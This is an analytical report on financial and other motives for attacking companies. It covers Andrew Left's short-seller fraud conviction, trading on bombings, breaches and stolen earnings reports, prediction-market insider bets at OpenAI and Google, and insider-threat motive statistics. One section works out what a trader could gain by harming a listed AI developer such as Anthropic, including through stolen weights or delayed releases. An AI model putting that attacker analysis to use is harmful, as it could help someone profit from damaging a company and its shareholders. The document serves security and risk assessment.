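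Much of the dispute was about the wording of a disclaimer in which Citron told readers that it might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that Left knew he would trade and should have said so. The jury asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

Left's best argument is that a short seller may close a trade before the share reaches his target price out of prudence rather than insincerity. A trader may honestly think a $100 share is worth $50 and still take a profit at $90, because the share could rise again before anyone else agrees with him, and a short seller's losses have no limit. The argument is weaker for Nvidia, where Left was looking for a thesis and fast money at the same time. It doesn't defend a statement like the one about Roku at all. If Left told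 his followers he was on the sidelines while he had a large bet open, that was false regardless of how long a short seller should hold a position.

His point about the size of the companies has some merit. Nvidia's share price rose by between 4% and 5% in the two hours after the tweet, but share prices can rise that much for many reasons. However, prosecutors only needed to show deceit in connection with his trading, and news organisations did report the tweet.

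The convictions may not be final. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jurors found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge the court had dismissed just before the trial. The charge was still listed as an 18th count on the out-of-date verdict form they filled in. Left's lawyers asked for a mistrial, and the judge, Virginia Phillips, said she would rule later. She set sentencing for 31 August. The main count carries a maximum of 25 years in prison. Left said he would appeal, which he could do once he was sentenced. As of early December 2026, the outcomes of the mistrial request, the sentencing and the appeal are unclear.

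The jury instructions are one likely ground of appeal. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge took the half-truth rule from *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case about what companies must disclose when they register shares for sale. He argues that Citron was not selling shares in itself and owed its social media followers no such duty. Block has a financial interest in the issue, but his objection is serious because a rule written for companies describing themselves may not suit outsiders giving opinions.

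Some people fear that the verdict will discourage honest research. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that it would scare short sellers "into silence". *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (Anders, Flodr and Holt, 2026), a memo from a law firm that often defends companies, leaves open whether the verdict will have that effect.

The early signs are milder than Zhang predicted. After the indictment, Muddy Waters added "possibly all" to its warning that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions when it published. Kerrisdale Capital, another short seller, sarcastically told readers to assume it would buy back "lots and lots" of the stock straight after publication. If a blunter disclaimer is enough to stay within the law, honest short sellers can comply easily, and readers learn something useful. Funding could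 be a bigger problem, as Institutional Investor reports that some institutions that fund activist short sellers are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to continue.

### Mitts's estimate and the case against it

Six cases are weak evidence of how often short and distort happens. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to measure this from share prices. He collected 1,720 critical articles about medium-sized and large American companies, published between 2010 and 2017 by pseudonymous authors who mostly wrote for the investment website Seeking Alpha.

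Mitts reasoned that a share price should stay down after a true accusation but recover from a false one once investors have checked it. He measured how far each share moved around the day of publication, beyond what the wider market would explain, and how much of the fall reversed over the following days. He found sharp reversals after the pseudonymous articles, along with options trading that suggested someone had bet on the price around publication. An analysis of writing style also suggested that some authors took a new pseudonym after investors stopped trusting the old one. He put the total mispricing at $20.1 billion.

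That figure estimates the market value temporarily lost across all the articles, though it is easy to misread as money stolen. Most of it went to nobody. An investor who held on through the dip lost nothing in the end, and an author with a few thousand dollars in options could have earned only a tiny part of it. The average is about $11.7 million an article. For a company worth $2 billion, that is roughly 0.6%, and many shares move that much on a day without any news. The pattern may be visible across 1,720 articles, but in most individual cases nobody could distinguish it from chance.

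Block's long 2022 rebuttal, *Distorting the Shorts*, disputed both the selection of articles and the conclusion that the reversals were a sign of manipulation. Securities Lawyer 101's *Andrew Left of Citron Research Indicted by the DOJ* mentions criticism from other finance professionals and an embarrassing accusation by Mitts against Israeli short sellers, based on a misunderstanding about Israeli currency. Neither Block nor Mitts was neutral. The Justice Department was investigating short sellers at the time, and Mitts had analysed trading for Burford Capital, a company that Block's firm had attacked.

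The inference is the weaker part of the study. Even if every article belonged in the sample, a price can fall and recover without any lie. Investors may overreact to an honest but thin argument, the company may publish a good answer, or short sellers may push the price back up by buying shares to close their positions. Honest writers may also use pseudonyms because companies sue their critics. If amateurs are more likely than professionals to hide their names, price drops after pseudonymous articles will reverse more often because the articles are worse.

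Mitts's method of looking for price reversals can also fail to detect deceit. A lie that nobody exposes may keep a price down for months, and the method would classify it as sound research. Left's alleged scheme would be hard to detect this way too, because investors could have been right to sell a company he criticised even if he misled them about his own position.

The data can support the narrower claim that share prices fell, on average, after critical articles by unnamed authors, and that the falls didn't last. This is a good reason for investors to distrust such articles and for regulators to look at who traded beforehand. The data don't show how many of the 1,720 authors lied, or how many had bet on the share price at all. To find that out, a researcher would need to match each pseudonym to a brokerage account, which regulators can do but academics generally can't.

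### AI companies among the targets

None of the cases that led to enforcement appears to have involved a false claim about an AI developer's models, research or safety. In the cases before Left's, the targeted companies made networking equipment, audio chips or drugs, built houses or processed payments.

Left's case involves AI mainly through Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train most large models. He bet that Nvidia's shares would rise and talked them up, so the alleged fraud used the company's stock without attacking the company. Investors who bought after his tweet were the ones who stood to lose. The price fell back to $144 the next day, about where it had started.

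Moneywise's *Famed short-seller Andrew Left says he was 'criminally convicted on manipulating Nvidia* quotes Left as saying that he was also convicted over Facebook and Tesla. Facebook, now Meta, develops large AI models, so if "AI developer" is broadly defined, the enforcement case involved one AI developer's shares. But neither of the Justice Department's announcements of the verdict mentions Facebook or any claim about its AI work.

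The absence of AI developers from the list is weak evidence that they are safe from this kind of attack. For most of the period, several leading developers were private companies whose shares didn't trade, so nobody could sell those shares short. A false report about a private developer could still lower the share price of a listed company that supplies its chips or owns part of it, and an attacker could bet against those shares instead.

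## Causing or exploiting real harm to profit from trading

A bet against a company pays as much when the bad news is true as when it is false. Traders have made money, or tried to, from a bombing, data breaches, stolen earnings reports and a real flaw in a medical device, though some of them attacked nobody. Their trades look similar in a broker's records but differ in who harms the company and what moves the price.

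| Act | Who harms the company | What moves the price | Motive under the two-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm in order to trade on it | The trader or an accomplice | The harm | Indirect profit |
| Trading on advance knowledge of harm done by others | Somebody else | News of the harm | None, because the trader is not the attacker |
| Stealing unpublished news to trade on it | The thief, by taking the information | The company's own announcement | Closest to direct gain |
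| Publishing a true flaw after taking a position | Nobody, if the finder broke no law | The publication | None, because there is no attack |

Trading on stolen company news is hard to classify. The thief profits from investors' reactions, but investors are reacting to the company's results and don't know about the theft. The thief wants an accurate document and an undisturbed market, so the crime is closer to selling stolen goods than to sabotage.

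### The Dortmund bus bombing

On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, then Germany's only listed football club, as it left a hotel for a match, and one player was injured. A note attributed the attack to Islamists, and the authorities also considered left-wing and right-wing extremists. According to The New Arab's *Dortmund bus bombing carried out by market 'speculator'*, a tip from the financial sector pointed to Sergej W., a guest at the same hotel. He had bought 15,000 put options on the club's shares on the day of the bombing, with a loan he had taken out the week before. Police arrested him ten days after the attack.

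Prosecutors said he had put about €26,000 into options and similar contracts and hoped to make €500,000, about 19 times his stake (The Local, *Dortmund team-bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence*). According to World Soccer Talk (2018), he allegedly sold the options a few days later and made €5,900.

A court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder in November 2018 and sentenced him to 14 years. He said he had meant only to spread fear and bring the shares down, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018), while prosecutors argued that he wanted to kill as many players as possible. The prosecutors' version makes more financial sense, because the attack earned him very little even though it injured a player, so a scare that hurt nobody could hardly have earned him half a million.

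The Dortmund case is the clearest example of someone causing harm in order to trade on it, and it shows how easily this motive can be miscoded. An analyst who relied on the note would have recorded the motive as ideology. The trading records showed that it was financial, and they existed only because the attacker needed a broker to place the bet.

### Trading before a breach becomes public

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Its shares fell by about a third in the week after it announced the breach. Two employees who had no part in the hack traded on the breach before the announcement. Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a manager, had been told he was building a website for a client's breach, but he worked out that the breach was Equifax's own. He spent about $2,200 on put options and made more than $75,000. Jun Ying sold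 his shares and avoided a loss of more than $117,000. Ying went to prison for four months, and Bonthu got eight months of home confinement.

Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, investigated whether trading on advance knowledge of breaches is common. They matched listed companies that had announced a breach with similar companies that had not, then compared how many options contracts were traded and how many were outstanding in each group before the announcements. Both numbers were abnormal for the breached companies, and the result held under other ways of matching the companies. They concluded that some traders learn of breaches early and profit from them.

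The study can't show who those traders were. They might have been the hackers, but employees, lawyers and security consultants often know about a breach before the public does. The law firm Freshfields makes the same point about a similar study, which describes the patterns only as "consistent with" insider trading. Matching can pair companies of similar size in the same industry, but it can't rule out that some investors bet against a hacked company because they already thought it was badly run, and badly run companies may be easier to hack.

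That explanation is harder to dismiss for *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019), which found unusual trading in put options beginning about nine months before breach announcements and again at about three months. A hacker might know about a breach nine months before it was announced, but over such a long period traders also have many other reasons to bet against a company.

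There is more direct evidence about company insiders. *Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) examined 807 non-routine share sales by 170 corporate insiders in the three months before 192 breach announcements. Selling early saved each insider an average of $35,017 per breach. Some of them may not have known about the breach and may have sold for other reasons, such as buying a house. Many employees of AI developers own shares, so one who learns of an undisclosed breach can profit by selling them, without using options or a short position.

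None of these studies found anyone who hacked a company in order to bet against it. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, have at least advertised the idea. In April 2021, a gang called DarkSide announced on its website that it was attacking companies listed on Nasdaq and other exchanges. It offered to tip off traders before naming any victim that refused to pay, so that they could profit when the shares fell.

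No trade based on DarkSide's offer is publicly known. The offer may have been mainly a threat, since fear of a falling share price gives a publicly traded victim another reason to pay. In that case the motive was still direct gain from the ransom. The gang's most famous victim, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, had no publicly traded shares to bet against, and it paid a ransom of about $4.4 million the following month.

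### Stolen earnings reports

Vladislav Klyushin's scheme was far more profitable than any known attempt to trade on damage. Between 2018 and 2020, Klyushin, who owned an information technology firm in Moscow, and his associates traded on hundreds of companies' earnings reports before they were published. The group got the reports through two filing agents, firms that help companies submit documents to the SEC, so they did not have to break into the companies themselves. They invested $9 million and made nearly $100 million, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

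The Justice Department's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* puts the total at about $93 million. A jury convicted Klyushin in February 2023, and that September a judge sentenced him to nine years and ordered him to forfeit $34,065,419. In August 2024 President Biden commuted the sentence, and Klyushin returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange.

Harm had little to do with the success of Klyushin's group, which knew roughly which way each share would go and so could profit from many ordinary rises and falls. Sergej W., by contrast, needed one enormous fall. The losers were mostly the investors on the other side of the group's trades. A developer would have found no damage to its own systems.

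American insider trading law was somewhat hard to apply to such cases because insider trading usually involves breaking a duty to the company or to the source of the information, and a hacker who has never worked for either owes them no such duty. In 2009 an appeals court considered the case of a trader accused of hacking into a company's results a few hours before their release. It held that lying to a computer system about one's identity to get the news could count as deception under securities law, even without such a duty. The SEC (2025) likewise said Klyushin's group had "deceptively obtained" the earnings reports.

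### A true flaw in a pacemaker

On 25 August 2016 Carson Block's firm, Muddy Waters, announced that it had bet against St. Jude Medical because the company's pacemakers and other heart devices were vulnerable to hackers. The research came from MedSec, a security company that had a financial arrangement with Muddy Waters, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Muddy Waters estimated that the devices brought in about 46% of St. Jude's revenue. The shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed about 5% down.

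St. Jude sued both firms in September, alleging that they had spread false claims to profit from a fall in its share price. Researchers at the University of Michigan had already reviewed the report and concluded that its evidence did not prove the flaws existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). But the Food and Drug Administration later confirmed the security problems, according to DAIC (2016), a cardiology trade publication that updated its article afterwards. In April 2017 the agency sent St. Jude and its new owner, Abbott, a warning letter saying that St. Jude had failed to deal with the problems properly. Abbott later settled the lawsuit.

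Security researchers normally tell a manufacturer about a flaw and give it time to produce a fix before they publish. MedSec instead took its findings to an investor. In its defence, such research is expensive, and manufacturers can ignore a private warning for years but would find it difficult to ignore a falling share price. However, patients had to live for months with a device that the newspapers said was unsafe. The arrangement also rewards the findings that frighten investors most, which may not be the best supported. The Michigan review suggests that this was a real problem, even though the report turned out to be right about the flaws.

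A researcher could do the same to a listed AI developer, for instance by showing that its model leaks customers' data. This is criticism, not an attack, if the claim is true and the researcher does not mislead investors about their own trades the way a jury found Andrew Left did. But anyone who breaks into a developer's network to look for damaging information has attacked it for indirect profit, even if everything they publish is accurate.

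### Bets on model releases

Prediction markets have made inside information valuable even when it would not move a share price. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as the release of a new model by a certain date. A contract that costs 20 cents might pay a dollar, whether or not the developer has listed shares. Bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in December 2025, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*.

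OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction market bets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report that an OpenAI executive told staff the employee had used confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

The same report mentions 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts that Polymarket's traders use. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the launch, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The Information found four accounts that together made over $13,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025.

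These patterns justify an investigation but don't prove that OpenAI's staff were trading. With millions of dollars at stake, some new accounts will win by luck, and those are the accounts people notice afterwards. Rumours about launches also circulate publicly.

Researchers are trying to build better tests. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a score for how much of the eventual answer had already leaked into a market's price. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) applied a version of the score to 18 markets on the US-Iran conflict, but only one had all the data the method needed.

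In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used an internal tool to look up confidential data and, between October and December 2025, risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket bets under the name "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly made about $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives, filed a civil complaint on the same day.

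Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case against Spagnuolo as the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, arguing in effect that he was just gambling. The outcome of that request is unclear.

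If the allegations are true, Spagnuolo did much the same thing as Klyushin, except that Spagnuolo's employer had given him access to the data. The bets apparently concerned Google's annual list of popular searches, so this would not be a serious incident, but an engineer might cause one by betting on a research breakthrough and thereby revealing it.

Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026). Employers have been slower to act. Semafor asked more than 100 companies in March about their policies, and few had explicit rules on prediction markets, though OpenAI had recently updated its own (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). Apple announced restrictions on its staff in November.

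The reports so far describe people who knew what was going to happen, but an employee may also be able to decide the outcome. Someone who has bet on a prediction market that a model will not be released by Friday could profit by delaying it, even if the delay did not reduce the company's value. That would be causing harm in order to trade on it, on a scale that one person could manage. There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI developer has done this, and the winnings would be limited to what other people had staked.

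### What a fall in Anthropic's shares would pay

Anthropic went public in November 2026, joining Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the listed companies that develop large models. The Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The table shows what a trader with $1 million could have made from a fall from that level by selling short or buying put options. It assumes the options cost $4 per $100 of shares and give the right to sell at the current price, and that the trader holds them until they expire. It ignores fees.

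| Fall in share price | Market value lost | Result of a $1 million short position | Result of $1 million in put options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17.5 billion | $10,000 gain | $750,000 loss |
| 5% | $87.5 billion | $50,000 gain | $250,000 gain |
| 20% | $350 billion | $200,000 gain | $4 million gain |

For every dollar the short seller gains, Anthropic's shareholders lose $1.75 million. That ratio is the same however far the price falls, because it depends only on the size of the bet relative to the company. The shareholders' loss is therefore almost no guide to how tempting an attack would be. The damage that caused the loss may also last after the share price recovers.

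A gain of $50,000 is a poor reward for risking prison, but some people would still take the risk. Bonthu risked his career for not much more. An attacker who wants to get rich needs a much larger position, a much larger fall in the share price, or options. That makes the attacker more likely to cause more serious harm, as apparently happened in Dortmund, and to make trades that investigators can trace. But trading records are more useful for catching the trader than for preventing the attack. A $10 million short position would stand out in a football club's shares but not in Anthropic's, and investigators would probably find it only by working backwards from the harm.

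The attacker's main difficulty is that the share price usually falls too little. Studies cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019) found large negative returns when companies disclosed breaches, but one of them, by Kamiya and colleagues, found an average fall of only roughly 1% over a few days when hackers had taken customers' financial information. After a 1% fall, the options buyer in the table loses three-quarters of the stake. Equifax's fall of about a third was exceptional. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, discussing the Mitts and Talley study in *Is Cyber-Insider Trading Illegal?*, doubted that such trading could be very lucrative, because breaches tend not to be very bad news.

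Ordinary price movements can easily outweigh a fall of 1%, or even 5%. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above the offer price on the first day and dropped below it within a week. That is a fall of more than 14% with no known attack. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price. Anyone who had sold $1 million of shares short at the end of the first day and kept the position open until then would have had a loss of about $240,000.

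The averages come mostly from thefts of customer data, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of stealing an AI developer's model weights. Customers usually stay with a company after a breach, but a developer whose weights became public would lose exclusive control of its product. Investors have reacted strongly to news about competition in AI. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, because investors worried about a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although nobody had stolen or damaged anything. A theft of weights might cause a similar fall, or investors might react little because the developer would soon have a better model. No listed developer has publicly suffered such a theft, so a trader planning one would have to guess how much money it would make.

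## What share of incidents each motive accounts for

No public dataset appears to cover incidents at AI developers as a group, so the share of serious incidents motivated by revenge, conviction, rivalry or a bet on the share price is unknown. The AI Incident Database and similar collections record harm that AI systems cause, not attacks on the companies that build them.

General records of insider crime don't separate AI developers from other victims. Verizon usually sorts victims by two-digit industry codes, which group software publishers with newspapers and telephone companies. CERT, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has its own collection of cases. According to the institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, only 6.5% of the victims in that collection were in information technology, compared with 28% in finance and insurance and 20% in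 public administration.

The general records also differ from each other. Revenge was a motive in 84% of cases in one and 4% in another. Both figures may well be accurate for the cases they cover, because the researchers collected different kinds of incidents and coded them by different rules.

### How common is revenge?

The 84% figure comes from the 2005 sabotage study by Keeney and colleagues. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2005) objected in *Insider Threats* that the study was mostly about destructive acts and seemed to ignore crimes such as embezzlement, so "of course the major motive is going to be revenge against the employer."

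A later report from the same project, by Eileen Kowalski, Dawn Cappelli and Andrew Moore (2008), covers a more varied group of 52 incidents, committed by 57 insiders at American information technology and telecommunications companies between 1996 and 2002. Of these, 24 involved only sabotage, 11 only theft of intellectual property and 8 only fraud. Another six combined sabotage with theft, and three combined fraud with theft.

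Kowalski and colleagues found that 56% of the insiders wanted revenge and 37% wanted financial gain. Thirty percent wanted to redress a grievance, 12% acted out of dissatisfaction with company policies, and 11% wanted to take information to a new employer. The figures overlap because 53% of the insiders had more than one motive.

The report's key findings describe revenge as the main motive in just over half the cases, but the underlying data show only that revenge was at least part of the motive for 56% of the insiders. That figure would include an employee who stole mainly for money but also resented a supervisor.

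Revenge accounts for a much lower share in CERT's larger collection. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,105 insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse. Analysts assigned them about 1,319 motive codes, so some insiders have more than one. The most common motive applies to 775 insiders (about 70%), and no other applies to more than 146 (about 13%). Revenge is very unlikely to be the most common motive, because only 51 insiders (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, so its share is probably 13% at most. Of those 51, 34 committed sabotage.

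Verizon reports the lowest figure for grudges. Its 2026 report covers 1,141 incidents in which people deliberately misused their access, 766 of them confirmed breaches. A grudge was a motive in 4% of the breaches, convenience in 60%, financial gain in 33%, espionage in 4%, fun in 2% and something else in 2%.

Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. That breaks the rules, but few people would call it an attack. If we exclude the convenience cases and assume that none of them had a second motive, the remaining 40% of breaches would be about 80% financial, with grudges and espionage at about 10% each. Verizon's figure for revenge would then be close to the ceiling implied by CERT's collection.

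Even the adjusted figure probably understates revenge. It covers only breaches, so it excludes sabotage that disclosed no data and most former employees, whom Verizon counts as external. Former employees made up 47% of the insiders in the 2008 report.

Software specialists may have different motives from other insiders. The Software Engineering Institute reports that in a small group of CERT cases involving programming techniques, ten insiders acted from revenge and four for financial gain. Programmers resemble an AI developer's engineers more closely than bank clerks do. But some of these insiders planted logic bombs, hidden programs that do damage when triggered, so selecting cases by technique favoured sabotage.

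### Rivalry, loyalty and conviction

Competitors recruited or induced 29 of the insiders in CERT's 2019 figures (about 2.6%). The Software Engineering Institute reports 2.4%, which doesn't match its total. Outsiders of any kind recruited or induced 157 (14%).

The figure for competitors understates rivalry as a motive because it counts only people someone else recruited. An engineer who copies files and then offers them to a new employer would not be among the 29. In the Software Engineering Institute's later guide, the most common worrying behaviour before or around an incident is going to work for a competitor, with 89 cases, followed by disgruntlement, with 57.

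CERT's 2019 figures are of little use for measuring loyalty to a foreign state as a motive, because they cover domestic incidents and leave out espionage. The Defense Department's research centre PERSEREC keeps a separate record of American spies. In a 2008 report for the centre, Katherine Herbig studied 173 Americans who had spied, or tried to, since 1947. She found that divided loyalties had become the most common motive since 1990, and that about 80% of the spies from that period received no payment.

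Spies who were never paid may still have been motivated by money. Some are arrested before anyone can pay them, and the two-question test depends on what they expected. Still, the contrast with CERT's fraud cases is large enough to show that the mix of motives depends heavily on the type of crime. Most of Herbig's subjects also had access to government secrets, so they had something to offer a foreign state that an ordinary employee doesn't.

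In 2013, Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, published a study of more than 120 British insider cases. It identified financial gain as the primary motive in 47% of cases, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%, and revenge in 6%. More than half of the insiders therefore acted mainly for something other than money.

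Ideology accounts for a far larger share of cases in the British study than in the American records, probably because the two cover different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the British cases involved unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information, which is what an insider with a cause is likely to do. CERT puts the disclosure of information that an insider "believed should be in the public domain" in a miscellaneous category, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Same Threat, Different Day* (2019). CERT's motive figures cover four other categories, so its files could contain many principled leakers who are missing from those figures.

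Verizon lists no separate share for ideology in its misuse cases. Its industry figures, which mostly concern outsiders, suggest that motives vary with the target. Verizon found espionage behind 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but only 2% in healthcare. Ideology was behind 2% of breaches in education. A company that holds valuable research should expect a different set of attackers from a hospital, whatever the average across all industries.

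| Record | Sample and dates | How motives were coded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 sabotage study | 49 US incidents, 1996–2002 | Several motives allowed; percentages of cases with an answer | Revenge 84% |
| Kowalski and colleagues | 52 US incidents and 57 insiders, 1996–2002 | Same rule | Revenge 56%, financial gain 37% |
| Software Engineering Institute | About 1,105 US insiders; figures released in 2019 | Several motives allowed for each insider | Leading motive 70%, no other above 13% |
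| Verizon | 766 misuse breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Several VERIS motives allowed for each breach | Convenience 60%, financial 33%, grudge 4%, espionage 4% |
| British insider study | More than 120 cases, published in 2013 | One primary motive for each case | Financial 47%, ideology 20%, recognition 14%, loyalty 14%, revenge 6% |
| PERSEREC espionage study | 173 American spies, 1947–2007 | Sole and multiple motives recorded | Divided loyalties most common since 1990 |

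### Why the answers differ so much

The type of incident explains much of the range. People who wipe servers are usually angry, while people who falsify payments usually want money. Some of this is true by definition. CERT's definition of fraud requires "personal gain" or a theft of information that leads to fraud, so money will be the main motive in any set of cases collected under it.

CERT's categories used to depend even more openly on motive. The 2009 edition of its guide had one category for theft or modification "for financial gain" and another for theft "for business advantage". In 2012 the centre replaced them with fraud and theft of intellectual property, according to the Software Engineering Institute (2018). The new names are better because they describe the act, so an analyst can classify a theft without first deciding why someone committed it.

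However, incident type can't explain all of the variation. In the 2005 study, other people had perceived 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled. The figure was 32% for the more varied group in the 2008 report. TechTarget reports 17% from a 2012 study of financial-sector fraud by CERT and the Department of Homeland Security. All three figures are far above the 4.6% in CERT's larger collection.

A rough calculation shows that something else must be lowering that last figure. Of 64 insiders in a New York subset of CERT's cases, nine (14%) committed only sabotage. If the same share held for all 1,105 insiders, about 155 would be saboteurs. Only 34 of the disgruntled insiders committed sabotage, so about 22% of the saboteurs would have shown signs of disgruntlement, compared with 57% in 2005.

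Missing information is the most likely explanation for the low 4.6% figure. The percentages from 2005 and 2008 leave out cases with no answer, while the 4.6% is a share of all insiders in the collection, including those whose court files don't mention their mood. Nobody may have asked about it in those cases. The 4.6% is better read as the share of insiders whose disgruntlement was recorded.

#### Cases that never reach a dataset

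CERT's 2019 motive figures exclude cases that were dismissed or settled out of court, and most of the remaining cases went through federal criminal courts. This probably lowers the share attributed to rivalry, because a company that suspects a departing engineer of taking files can sue, recover the files and settle. For example, the dispute between xAI and Xuechen Li would be excluded if they settled it.

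Many incidents never reach court. Kowalski and colleagues give three reasons why organisations don't report insiders: the damage was too small to prosecute, the evidence was too weak, or the organisation feared bad publicity. All three reasons could apply to sabotaged model training.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) warns that CERT's cases also leave out insiders who were never caught. It is hard to know which motive this undercounts most. Deleting a database in anger is an obvious crime, so revenge is more likely to be recorded, while a spy who copies a few documents each month may go unnoticed for years. But a patient saboteur may also go unnoticed, and a fraudster sometimes leaves payments that an auditor can trace.

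Changes in who supplies the data can affect the reported share of each motive as much as changes in what insiders do. Financial gain accounted for 47.8% in Verizon's 2019 insider report, according to JD Supra, and 89% of insider motives in its 2023 edition, according to HackerNoon. In 2026 it was 33% for misuse breaches. The three groups may not be strictly comparable, but it would be surprising if insiders' motives had changed this much between 2019 and 2026.

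Verizon observed more convenience cases in 2026, which lowers the percentages for other motives. It also attributes part of the recent decline in misuse breaches to changes in its contributors and in how well they detect malicious insiders. A developer that based its plans on a single edition could therefore mistake a change in Verizon's sources for a change in the threat.

#### The choice of total

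The share of breaches motivated by grudges depends on which total is used. If Verizon knew the motive in all 766 misuse breaches, the 4% attributed to grudges would be about 31 cases. That is about 10% of the misuse breaches that remain after removing those motivated by convenience, but only about 0.1% of the more than 22,000 breaches in the whole report. Outside criminals caused most of those 22,000, so Verizon's overall figures are a poor guide to insiders.

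A count of incidents also gives a $5,000 fraud the same weight as the destruction of a company's main product. If a company suffers nine frauds that cost $100,000 each and one act of revenge that costs $10 million, revenge accounts for 10% of the incidents but about 92% of the damage.

Damage is usually the better measure for someone deciding what to protect, but one extreme case can dominate the result. If a dataset included the $4 billion fall in Ubiquiti's market value after Nickolas Sharp planted his stories, his motives would outweigh those of nearly everyone else, and an analyst would still have to decide how to divide the loss between grievance and self-protection. Recovery costs, lost customers and a temporary fall in the share price are also different kinds of loss, so adding them together can produce a precise figure with little meaning.

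### How the mix of incidents changes the answer

The effect of incident type can be calculated. The overall share of a motive is the sum, over all types of incident, of how common each type is multiplied by how common the motive is within it. With three types, the calculation for revenge is:

Overall share = (fraud's share × revenge within fraud) + (theft's share × revenge within theft) + (sabotage's share × revenge within sabotage)

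In the 2005 study, revenge was a motive in 84% of sabotage incidents. No equally good figure exists for fraud or theft of secrets, but the 2008 report allows a rough estimate for the two together. Sabotage featured in 30 of its 52 incidents, or 58%. If revenge was a motive in 84% of those, they account for about 48 percentage points of the overall 56%. The remaining 8 points must come from the other 42% of incidents, so revenge was a motive in roughly 18% of them.

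This estimate combines counts of incidents with counts of insiders and assumes that saboteurs in the technology sector resembled those in the 2005 study, but it is good enough for an illustration. The table assumes that revenge is a motive in 10% of frauds and 25% of thefts of secrets, which together give about 18% for the non-sabotage incidents in the 2008 report. Both mixes of incidents are also assumptions. The first is close to the mix in the series' 2004 report on banking and finance, where 15 of the 23 incidents involved fraud, four theft of intellectual property and four sabotage.

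| Type of incident | Revenge within the type | Fraud-heavy mix | Contribution | Sabotage-and-theft mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% (assumed) | 70% | 7.0 points | 10% | 1.0 point |
| Theft of secrets | 25% (assumed) | 15% | 3.8 points | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Sabotage | 84% | 15% | 12.6 points | 40% | 33.6 points |
| All incidents | | 100% | **23%** | 100% | **47%** |

Revenge is about twice as common in the second mix as in the first, although it motivates the same share of each type of crime in both. The difference remains even if the figure for sabotage is too high. If revenge were behind only 60% of sabotage, it would account for about 20% of incidents in the first mix and 38% in the second.

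An AI developer probably resembles the second mix more than the first, because its research is worth far more than what an employee could take through false expense claims or invoices. If so, the figures for revenge in fraud-heavy collections are likely too low for an AI developer. But 47% isn't an estimate for AI developers, because it comes from a mix that nobody has measured and leaves out outside attackers.

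The calculation works for other motives as well, given figures for each type of incident, but those are harder to find.

### A tally of incidents at AI developers

Eleven of the episodes described in earlier sections involved an AI developer, its staff or its confidential information. Six are serious incidents or might be, depending on what the courts find and how much harm counts as major:

- Linwei Ding's theft from Google
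- Xuechen Li's alleged theft from xAI
- Tian Keyu's interference with training at ByteDance
- the engineer Wang's deletion of another department's models in Beijing
- the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, of which Daniel Moreno-Gama is accused
- the recording device that Abdulrahman Alfozan is accused of hiding at OpenAI

The other five incidents are the gunfire near Altman's home, one man's threats against Anthropic's staff, the South Korean threat to Anthropic, the prediction-market bets over which OpenAI dismissed an employee, and Michele Spagnuolo's alleged bets on Google's data.

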